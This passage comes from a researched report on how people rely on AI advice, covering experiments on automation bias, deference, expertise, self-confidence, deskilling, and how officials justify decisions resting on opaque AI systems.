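Chen, Luo and Sra then added further aids. The AI asked some participants questions to make them reflect on its suggestion, and others had to state how confident they were. Neither aid significantly improved accuracy, and the researchers think both may have lowered it by demanding too much effort. This is weak evidence, since only 18 people tested each aid. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the other aids led to an improvement. It was text explanations according to the summary, but visual ones according to the results.

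#### Why the results might differ

Buçinca and others compared answering first with seeing a recommendation and an explanation together. If the explanation itself encouraged people to accept wrong advice, answering first would look better by comparison. Spillner and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both procedures with and without explanations. But this difference in design can't fully explain why the results differ, because Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance from answering first even among people who saw explanations.

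People's ability at the task may matter more. In the dropout experiment, people's first answers were right 67% of the time and the system was right 73% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that their mistakes were independent, both would be right for about 49 students out of 100 and both wrong for about 9. Only the system would be right for about 24, and only the person for about 18.

When the person and the system disagree, the system is right 24 times out of 42, or 57% of the time, so someone with no other evidence would do slightly better by switching to its answer. Having just struggled with the case, they may also realise how unsure they are. If people's first answers were right 80% of the time, the system would be right in only 40% of disagreements, and they would do better to keep their own answers. Deciding first may therefore protect people who are good at the task while making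 others more willing to defer to the system.

By the same arithmetic, the person's first answer matches the system's wrong answer in 9 of its 27 mistakes. The procedure doesn't help in these cases because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. The person may also become more certain of the wrong answer because the system seems to confirm it.

Comparing a person's first answer with the system's can still show which cases need a closer look. In this example, the two are right 85% of the time when they agree, but neither is very reliable when they disagree. An office could have officers record a first answer and send only the disagreements to a colleague, who would review 42 of every 100 students and could find up to 18 of the system's mistakes. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the system's confidence is low, which would take less work but miss any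 mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

Thinking for longer may also lead people to reject good advice. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but students who spent longer on the right solutions rejected more of them (0.35). The researchers did not control how long students took, so students who already doubted a solution may have spent longer because they were working on the puzzle themselves. Even so, a trial of a compulsory delay should measure how often people accept right advice as well as wrong advice.

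### Does knowing more about AI make people overconfident?

Training could also do harm by making people too sure of themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer twenty questions from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparable group without AI, but thought they had got about 17 right. People who scored higher on AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

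Without AI, people who do badly on this test usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT. A second experiment, which paid its 452 participants for judging their performance accurately, found similar results.

This does not show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Nobody in the experiment received any training. AI literacy was measured after the test, with a questionnaire in which people rated their own knowledge and skills. Someone with a generally high opinion of their own abilities would tend to rate both their AI literacy and their test performance highly. A test of what people knew about AI might have given a different result.

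Training could still make people check recommendations less, if it raises their confidence more than their skill at catching mistakes. The videos tested by Cao and others increased both people's knowledge and their confidence in their own ability.

Using AI can make it harder for people to judge how well they are doing. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions while AI gave them different amounts of help in remembering and judging information. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked without help.

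*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) studied 704 people, some of whom received metacognitive feedback, which is meant to make people more aware of their own thinking. The feedback reduced how much of the work they left to an AI assistant, but did not make them significantly better at predicting their score on a final test or at telling which of their answers were right.

In that experiment, people in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of a maximum of six. Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because people were judging something different. In the law-school experiment, they rated answers they had already produced with ChatGPT, and its fluent reasoning may have made those answers seem better than they were. Predicting a test score is a different kind of judgement, so AI use does not always lead to overconfidence.

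Overconfidence can also lead to either kind of mistake. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Participants in the law-school experiment instead overestimated the answers they had produced with ChatGPT. That kind of overconfidence seems more likely to stop people from checking the AI's work.

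The support office could measure both when it evaluates a course. Before and after training, officers could judge one set of old cases alone and another with the predictor, then estimate their score on each set. If their estimates rose more than their scores on the cases they judged alone, the course would have made them too confident in their own judgement. If this happened only on the cases they judged with the predictor, the course would have made them too confident in what they and the predictor could do together.

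## Does expertise or experience protect against wrong advice?

Many people who receive AI advice have spent years in their jobs, so they might catch a bad recommendation without special training. That would depend on whether those years have taught them about their subject, about AI or about one particular system. Experience with a system may not help at all. An officer who has used the dropout predictor for three years may have learned where it fails, or may just have got used to accepting its predictions.

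### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics.

The lay people read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They then decided whether each of twelve photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model also gave an answer for each photograph and was right on ten. Some people saw only the model's answer and confidence score. Others got a heat map, similar photographs or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

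The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and a separate model's diagnosis and asked it to justify that diagnosis, so when the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation still supported it. They also told GPT-4V to list only features it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made its explanations sound more confident.

On average, the AI's help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

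| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Explanation A in the hundred-case example shows the same pattern.

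Poor explanations could still persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations improved accuracy about 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or sets of similar photographs did.

The written explanations rarely invented features but more often exaggerated ambiguous ones. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader who checked the photograph would find some support for the wrong answer.

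#### How accurate must the AI be?

If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the written explanation and the bare answer do equally well when

p × 13.4 − (1 − p) × 21.1 = p × 8.6 − (1 − p) × 14.6

This gives p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. The written explanation leads to more correct decisions than the bare answer when p is above this value, and fewer when p is below it.

However, if the AI is right only 58% of the time, either kind of help would leave people about 1.3 points less accurate than they were alone. The bare answer stops helping when the AI's accuracy falls below about 63%, and the written explanation when it falls below about 61%. So if every mistake does equal harm, the written explanation does better than the bare answer whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth using.

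The choice changes if following wrong advice is much worse than not following right advice. In the experiment, where the AI was right 83% of the time, the written explanation led to about 4 more correct decisions per hundred when the AI was right and about 1.1 fewer when it was wrong. It would do more harm than good if each added mistake were at least 3.7 times as serious as each one avoided. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the AI tends to miss melanomas, which can kill, or to raise false alarms, which may lead only to an unnecessary appointment.

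The 58% figure is rough because the written explanation's advantage when the AI was right and its disadvantage when the AI was wrong were each too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There is stronger evidence that the explanation widened the gap between the two situations, by about 11 points. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI.

The AI mainly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for cancer. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points, which accounted for almost all the overall gain. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

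### Doctors and medical students

The doctors had a much harder task. They also saw twelve photographs, but had to enter up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma. The doctors had six years' experience on average, but they had no patient history and could not examine the patients.

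Working alone, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. With the AI's help, this rose to about 33%. They included the right diagnosis among their three in 16.1% of cases when working alone and about 60% with the AI. The AI was right in roughly 79% of cases, so the doctors would have scored far higher by copying its answer every time.

For doctors, the four kinds of help ranked in almost the reverse of their order for lay people. The bare answer improved the doctors' first diagnoses by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four.

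Written explanations seemed to help doctors judge how far to trust their own diagnoses. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw written explanations also matched their confidence to their accuracy better than those who saw other kinds of explanation. But judging by its reported significance, the 0.49 correlation seems to come from only about 26 doctors.

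Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential people was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice. That reading calls for caution, because the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, and the dropout experiment found the opposite effect, with people who answered first accepting more wrong predictions.

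### Did the doctors resist the AI's mistakes?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them from wrong advice. The doctors' accuracy did hold steady when the AI was wrong, but it was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not have fallen far.

The scoring also misses much of the wrong advice that doctors may have followed. When a lay person choosing between "melanoma" and "mole" switches to the AI's wrong answer, their first answer must have been right, so the score falls. When a doctor wrongly diagnoses a case of Lyme disease as "psoriasis" and then switches to the AI's wrong answer, "atopic dermatitis", the doctor has also followed wrong advice, but the score stays the same.

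Lay people with written explanations lost 21.1 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong, or about 30% of their correct answers if they started from their usual 69.7%. If doctors had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. About a quarter of the 153 doctors saw written explanations, with two or three wrong AI answers each, so this drop would amount to roughly three answers in the whole experiment and could easily go unnoticed.

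The medical students are a fairer comparison with the doctors because they did the same task. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. It was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease. Both results fit the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice.

But the definition of "deferential" doesn't separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. Suppose a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time never looks at the AI's advice. This doctor has a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two particular cases wrong, and so would probably count as deferential if the AI was wrong in those two cases. A lay person who is right 69.7% of the time has only a 9% chance of getting both wrong.

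Zewe reports that the most deferential people were also the least accurate without AI, but this finding has the same problem. Weaker performers would fit the definition of deferential more often even if they ignored the AI completely. The finding is still plausible, and lead author Orson Xu warns that the people who could benefit most from AI may be the easiest to mislead. A better test would count how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had written first.

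### Radiologists with more room to fall

An older experiment avoids this problem because its participants were good at the task. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and others asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each radiologist saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

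| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience partly protected participants against wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right.

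Some of the gap between the two columns comes from right suggestions helping people, and the table does not show how they would have done alone. Real products may make fewer errors than 12 in 40. A radiologist who saw a wrong suggestion once a month might be less alert to it, or might have had more time to learn what the product gets wrong.

Experts did better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. In some cases the AI had marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

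The kind of advice may explain the difference. The AI in the aneurysm study pointed to a particular place on the scan, where an expert could look and recognise a normal vessel. A suggested rating for a whole mammogram doesn't give a radiologist a specific place to check. But the aneurysm study had only 30 ratings in each group, too few to rule out a moderate effect on experts.

### Tutors who knew better, or thought they did

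Expertise can also make people reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups took a short lesson that recommended praising students for effort instead of ability. They then judged whether tutors' comments were good examples of praise, sometimes without help and sometimes with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time.

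The published averages for each group mix decisions made with and without advice. The table separates the two kinds of decision and shows a simple average of the four versions that included advice.

| Share of decisions that were wrong | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Comments the AI judged wrongly, without advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Comments the AI judged wrongly, with advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |
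| Comments the AI judged rightly, without advice | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Comments the AI judged rightly, with advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 points and the non-tutors' by 26, so tutors resisted it better. But they also benefited less from right advice. Since most of the advice was right, tutors with advice were right less often overall (71.6% of the time, compared with 75.5% for non-tutors). The tutors' caution would have helped overall only if the AI had been right in fewer than about 58% of cases, which happens to match the threshold for the skin cancer explanations.

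Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, perhaps because the lesson had closed any gap in knowledge. Tutoring had apparently made them more willing to trust their own judgement without improving it, at least on this task. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for non-tutors, so their job may not explain the whole difference.

Written reasons made both groups more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting parts of the comment did not significantly affect how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. In the MIT Solve experiment, experts and non-experts also responded to rationales in much the same way.

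A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is protected against wrong advice. The experienced radiologists could often recognise a wrong rating, while the tutors were mostly more reluctant to agree with the AI. An employer can find out which kind of expert it has by testing staff on old cases without AI.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; full article 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study knowledge of AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

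The researchers scored people's "AI background" based on their answers to two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or knowingly used it. They predicted that people with little background would avoid AI advice, people with a moderate amount would trust it too much, and people with a lot would fall somewhere between.

The results followed that pattern. People with the lowest scores switched answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. A little knowledge may make people feel they understand AI before they have learned where it fails.

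But a switch can correct a mistake as well as cause one. A separate analysis of people who did badly in the practice rounds gives better evidence. Of the switches that changed whether they were right, about half were improvements among people with the least AI background, rising to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helped some people decide which advice to take, as well as how much to take.

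Three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the fall from 25% to 16% depends on a small minority. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so a score that was unusual then may be ordinary now. Nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those with high scores may also have differed in other ways.

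#### Cadets at West Point

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, did the same aircraft task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

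The comparison may understate the difference between cadets and the public. People can switch to a wrong answer only if they started with the right one, and cadets probably started with the right one more often. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. If both groups' first answers in the later rounds were right at those rates, wrong advice changed about 10% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

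Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to accept because only about half the trials contained right advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of it. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even if it already agreed with the AI. It therefore cannot show whether the cadets' caution made them miss good advice, as the tutors' caution did.

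Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated. The cadets scored higher on AI background, and they switched nearly twice as often when an adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But once the researchers controlled for group, neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality, in the year they took the survey and in their reasons for taking part, since the cadets earned a little course credit. These cadets did better, but the study does not show which part of their education was responsible.

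### Knowing how good you are

People who are good at a task also need to know that they are. Suppose an officer is right about 60% of students and the predictor about 80%, their mistakes are independent, and they disagree about a student. The predictor is then right 73% of the time:

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

If the officer believes their own accuracy is 85%, the same calculation gives the predictor only a 41% chance of being right when they disagree. The officer therefore keeps their own answer and stays at 60% accuracy, when always siding with the predictor would give 80%.

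An expert can make the opposite mistake. An officer who is right 90% of the time should trust their own judgment when they disagree with the predictor, because the predictor is right in only 31% of those cases. But if the officer underestimates their own accuracy at 70%, the predictor seems to have a 63% chance of being right. The officer then defers to the predictor, and their accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

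*Knowing About Knowing*, by Gaole He and others, found the first kind of mistake in the 249-person experiment mentioned in the previous section. Koch also cites research by Shuai Ma and others in which people whose confidence better matched their ability relied on AI more sensibly and got better results with it.

A few practice cases with feedback may not be enough to correct a person's view of their own ability. In the nine-country survey, people who identified all five practice aircraft switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, while those who identified none did so more than 25% of the time. Relying less on the AI after a high practice score makes sense only if the score is reliable. Someone who guesses on five yes/no questions has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, and may then be confident enough to ignore good advice.

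Koch describes an experiment by Jingshu Li and others in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and the effect lasted after they stopped using it. An officer who works with an overconfident predictor could become too sure of their own decisions, including those they make without it.

In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch also cites, people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. Self-confidence may therefore encourage people to check an answer as well as dismiss it. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure whether people who reported more critical thinking caught more mistakes.

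### Does using AI wear away the skill to check it?

If subject knowledge gives the best protection, losing it would be serious. The students in the last section who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they could no longer use it, but they were still learning. Professionals might keep the skills they already have.

The most direct evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others of colonoscopies that doctors did *without* AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

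A drop of about a fifth is large, and the doctors were already trained. They may have started waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching the whole picture themselves. But comparing two periods cannot show that AI caused the drop, because the patients, staff or workload may also have changed. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just making less effort, which would be easier to reverse.

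The effect on patients depends on whether the AI is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor alone finds 70 of 100 growths, the AI finds 90, and their misses are independent. Together they would find 97. If the doctor's own rate fell by about a fifth, to 55, they would still find between 95 and 96. But when the system was down, the doctor would find 55 instead of 70. The loss would also matter more if the growths the AI misses are hard for people to see too.

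Most of the experiments on advice provide little evidence about this danger because they test what Kahn and colleagues call errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the system. A growth that the AI fails to mark can lead to an error of omission, in which the person does nothing because no alert appeared. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, as the experienced readers did with the harmless vessels, but to catch a growth the AI missed, the doctor has to keep searching when the absence of marks suggests there is nothing to find.

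Long use of an accurate system may make wrong advice harder to catch, even if people keep the skill to recognize it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

The colonoscopy clinics could see the drop because their doctors still did some examinations without AI. If the doctors had used AI in every examination, the clinics would have had no current record of how well they performed without it.

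## How can someone who cannot inspect the system justify a decision based on it?

Decision-makers eventually have to defend their decisions. An applicant may ask why the bank refused a loan, or a minister may ask why officials acted on a warning. The loan officer can't explain how the system arrived at an 80% risk of default. But a decision can still be based on good reasons even if the person who made it couldn't follow the system that recommended it.

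### Explaining the system and justifying the decision

Explaining why a system estimated 80% is different from justifying a bank's decision to refuse an applicant. If the estimate rose because the applicant typed their name without capital letters, even a faithful explanation would give the bank no good reason to refuse. But if the applicant's debts exceed a limit in the bank's lending policy, the loan officer has a good reason to refuse without knowing anything about the system.

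To justify refusing a loan, an officer needs evidence about the applicant that other people can check, such as a credit report. Evidence that the system didn't have is especially useful. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) used records from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, which doesn't fit easily into a form, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

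If the officer refuses the loan partly because of the system's estimate, the officer also has to know whether such estimates are well calibrated for similar applicants. The officer should have considered alternatives to refusal too, such as a smaller loan, and less obvious readings of the evidence, such as the possibility that the new job is a promotion.

Finally, a named person must be responsible for the decision and must have had the authority to decide otherwise. The way a firm talks about AI can weaken this responsibility. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a study in which more than 1,200 managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented an AI as an employee. They also held individuals 9 percentage points less accountable for errors and the AI 8 points more accountable.

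All this can fit in a short note in the file, such as this invented one: "Estimated default risk 80%. In last year's trial, in which we lent regardless of score, 39 of 50 applicants scored near 80% defaulted. Debts of €50,000 confirmed from credit report. Offered €5,000 instead, declined. Decided by M. Weber." The applicant, a manager or a court could challenge every line of the note, even though it doesn't describe how the system works.

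The note must also give Weber's real reasons for refusing. If Weber refused because of the score and only then looked for debts to mention, the note is a post-hoc explanation, and it may be no more faithful than a language model's explanation of its own behavior. One test is whether Weber would have refused if the score had been 20%. If not, the score was a reason for the decision, and Weber must include it in the note.

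Many employees face this temptation. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employees had to defend AI-generated decisions that they had not made and often did not fully understand. They rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that organisations may use explanations to avoid liability, or offer just enough information to discourage further questions.

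### What senior British officials wanted

The most detailed study of people in this position is by Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two government bodies commissioned it: the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which helps prepare assessments for ministers. Over seven months in 2023 and early 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials talked through a simulated crisis.

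After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an official review led by Lord Butler found that several key British intelligence judgements about Iraqi weapons had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. British intelligence analysts now have to describe the uncertainty in their assessments in standard terms.

In the election security exercise, the officials received assessments based on the output of an invented but technically plausible AI system, and had to discuss what to do. They examined this output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from interpretable sources. Only a minority asked for technical details such as how the developers had trained and tested the model.

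The officials also had more confidence in AI's ability to detect events than to establish causes. For example, anyone can look at the posts to check an AI's claim that 500 accounts posted the same message within a minute, but the posts alone can't confirm or rule out a claim that a foreign government ordered the messages to reduce turnout. The officials thought AI output was useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to look next, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

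Preferring events is a sensible rule of thumb, but AI gets events wrong too. In the visa official's case, the "known smuggler" claim came from a mistake about whose name a man had said on the phone.

Corroboration helps a great deal if the second source is independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign state runs one in ten of the account networks that analysts examine. The AI flags 80% of those networks and 10% of the others. The chance that a flagged network is foreign-run is

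(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

If an informant with the same error rates independently says the network is foreign-run, the chance that it is rises to 88%. If the informant is only repeating what someone said about the AI's finding, the chance stays at 47%. An official who asks for corroboration therefore also has to ask where the second source got its information.

The exercise showed how technical detail can exclude people from a discussion. Those who knew most about AI led the conversation, and the others could not take part in some of it. One participant who admitted knowing little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another would have needed to discuss the model with an expert before making a policy decision.

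#### Many measurements, one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose to simplify the technical information in stages. Analysts would start with measurements such as error rates, along with facts about where the model and its training data came from. They would reduce these to two judgements, how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been. They would then combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would feed into the standard wording of the assessment.

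That wording has two parts, according to the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The *Probability Yardstick* assigns phrases to ranges of probability, so "unlikely" means about 25–35% and "highly likely" about 80–90%. The *Analytical Confidence Rating* describes how solid the basis for the judgement is, as high, moderate or low. In the visa case, the 42% chance that the applicant's contact was the smuggler would have been described to the official as "a realistic possibility".

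A single rating is easy to read, but it hides differences that matter. Suppose two systems each check 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged (of 100) | 40 | 96 |
| Genuine accounts flagged (of 900) | 4 | 60 |
| Accounts judged correctly | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Chance that a flagged account is fake | 91% | 62% |
| Chance that an unflagged account is fake | 6.3% | 0.5% |

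Systems A and B are equally accurate, so they could get the same rating if both have been consistent. But an official who wants to shut down a flagged account should prefer A, which is rarely wrong when it flags one. An official who wants to announce that a list of accounts is clean should prefer B, because A misses more than half of the fakes.

The rating also doesn't show the reason for doubt. A model may get a low rating because its training data is poor or because it is too new to have a record. Waiting a year might fix the second problem but not the first. British practice partly addresses this by adding to each confidence rating a statement of what specifically remains uncertain, how that affects the assessment and, where appropriate, how to reduce the uncertainty. An analyst could say there that system A misses most fakes.

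#### Layers, briefings and accreditation

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers, with an assessment that makes sense to someone with no technical knowledge and a technical annex for anyone who asks for it. They also recommend giving officials basic training in AI and offering them a short expert briefing just before any high-stakes decision that depends on AI.

They don't think every use of AI needs a label. In most cases, the final assessment would say only that AI had played a part, and it could leave out minor uses, partly because detail about a tool may lead officials to give it too much weight. The analyst who writes the assessment would still be responsible for checking the model's error rates and allowing for them.

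Accreditation is the recommendation that most helps someone who cannot inspect a system. A central programme would check that each system meets minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency, with a record of its known biases. Each organisation would then approve the system for a particular problem, because a model that works well on English posts may fail on Urdu ones. An official could then justify relying on the system by citing who tested it, on what material and with what result.

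Some of the other proposals have the wrong goal. The training is meant partly to "build their trust", but more trust helps only if the system is trustworthy. Hughes and colleagues also expect that briefings may become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. But people tend to grow comfortable with a system as they get used to it, whether or not it has become more accurate. The briefings would also be optional, so officials who overestimated their understanding might skip them.

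As Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and the sixteen officials may have wanted to look careful. The AI's findings were fictitious and there was no comparison group, so the study shows what officials asked for, but not whether getting it would have improved their decisions. It also took place when AI was less common at work than it is now.

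Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach the rule that assessments must draw on all available information, because analysts can no longer read everything they collect.

The government has since taken more visible action on uncertainty in general than on AI. The guidance on the yardstick and confidence ratings, issued in March 2025, does not mention AI. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), issued on the same day, require assessments to be "auditable", with full references to the evidence. An *AI Risk Management Toolkit* now helps departments manage the risks of AI they buy or build, but it covers public bodies in general. The intelligence agencies do not appear to have announced standard terms for AI-related doubt or an accreditation programme, though they may have adopted them in secret.

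### Is a good record enough?

Accreditation depends on the idea that people can be justified in relying on something they don't understand if it has passed the right tests. The usual example is medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Afroogh and colleagues make the same point about paracetamol. If trials show that a drug works, a doctor has good grounds for prescribing it, and a plausible theory about why it should work can't replace the trials.

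The argument is sound as far as belief is concerned. If a system has been right in 90% of cases like this one, that is a reason to think it is right in this case too. An explanation that might not reflect how the system reached its recommendation adds little to that reason.

But "cases like this one" is hard to define. The dropout predictor had a good record overall but a poor one for adult students, and its supplier could quote the overall figure even when the student was an adult. Similarly, a drug that helps most patients in a trial may harm someone with a rare condition. Knowing how a drug works helps doctors foresee such exceptions.

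A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a supplier may replace an AI model every few months. The old model's record is then weak evidence about the new one. To get a record comparable to a drug trial, a bank would have to lend to some high-risk applicants, as in Weber's note.

#### What people are owed

Even an excellent record of accuracy may not satisfy a person harmed by a decision. If 90% of a bank's loan refusals are right, 100 of every 1,000 people refused would have repaid. The bank can quote the 90% to all of them, but the figure doesn't help any of the 100 show that they were wrongly refused. If the bank instead says that it refused because of debts of €50,000, an applicant who owes €5,000 can point out the mistake.

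People value reasons partly because they help justify a decision. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants said explanations of automated decisions could help people prepare an appeal, expose discrimination and find errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score. Some also thought that giving reasons shows respect, which matters even when the decision is correct and nobody appeals.

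The comparison with medicine suggests how the two positions fit together. A patient who asks why a doctor prescribed aspirin wants to know what the doctor thinks is wrong, how much the drug is likely to help, what the side effects are and what else they could try. The patient does not expect a lecture on biochemistry, and the doctor can answer these questions without knowing how the drug works. The drug's record justifies believing that it will help, and the doctor's other answers justify giving it to this patient.

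Lending decisions are harder to justify than prescriptions in one way, because a refused applicant has a stronger claim to reasons than a patient does. The patient takes the risk, gets the benefit and can decline the drug, whereas the applicant is harmed by a decision that protects the bank's money and had no say in which system the bank used. For a rain forecast, a good record is enough, because nobody has wronged the reader if the forecast is incorrect.

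A good record also can't justify choosing a black box when an explainable method would do as well. Hughes and colleagues advise analysts that using a black box creates unnecessary risk if an explainable method could fully answer the question. A record of accuracy also doesn't show whether a system achieves it in an acceptable way. A system that predicts loan defaults might be accurate partly because it uses the applicant's race.

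### Choosing not to see the reasons

An explanation could reveal this, if the decision-maker looks at it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people want to look. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000 to people without jobs. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 people took part and that, for each pair of borrowers, an AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation or override it and approve both loans.

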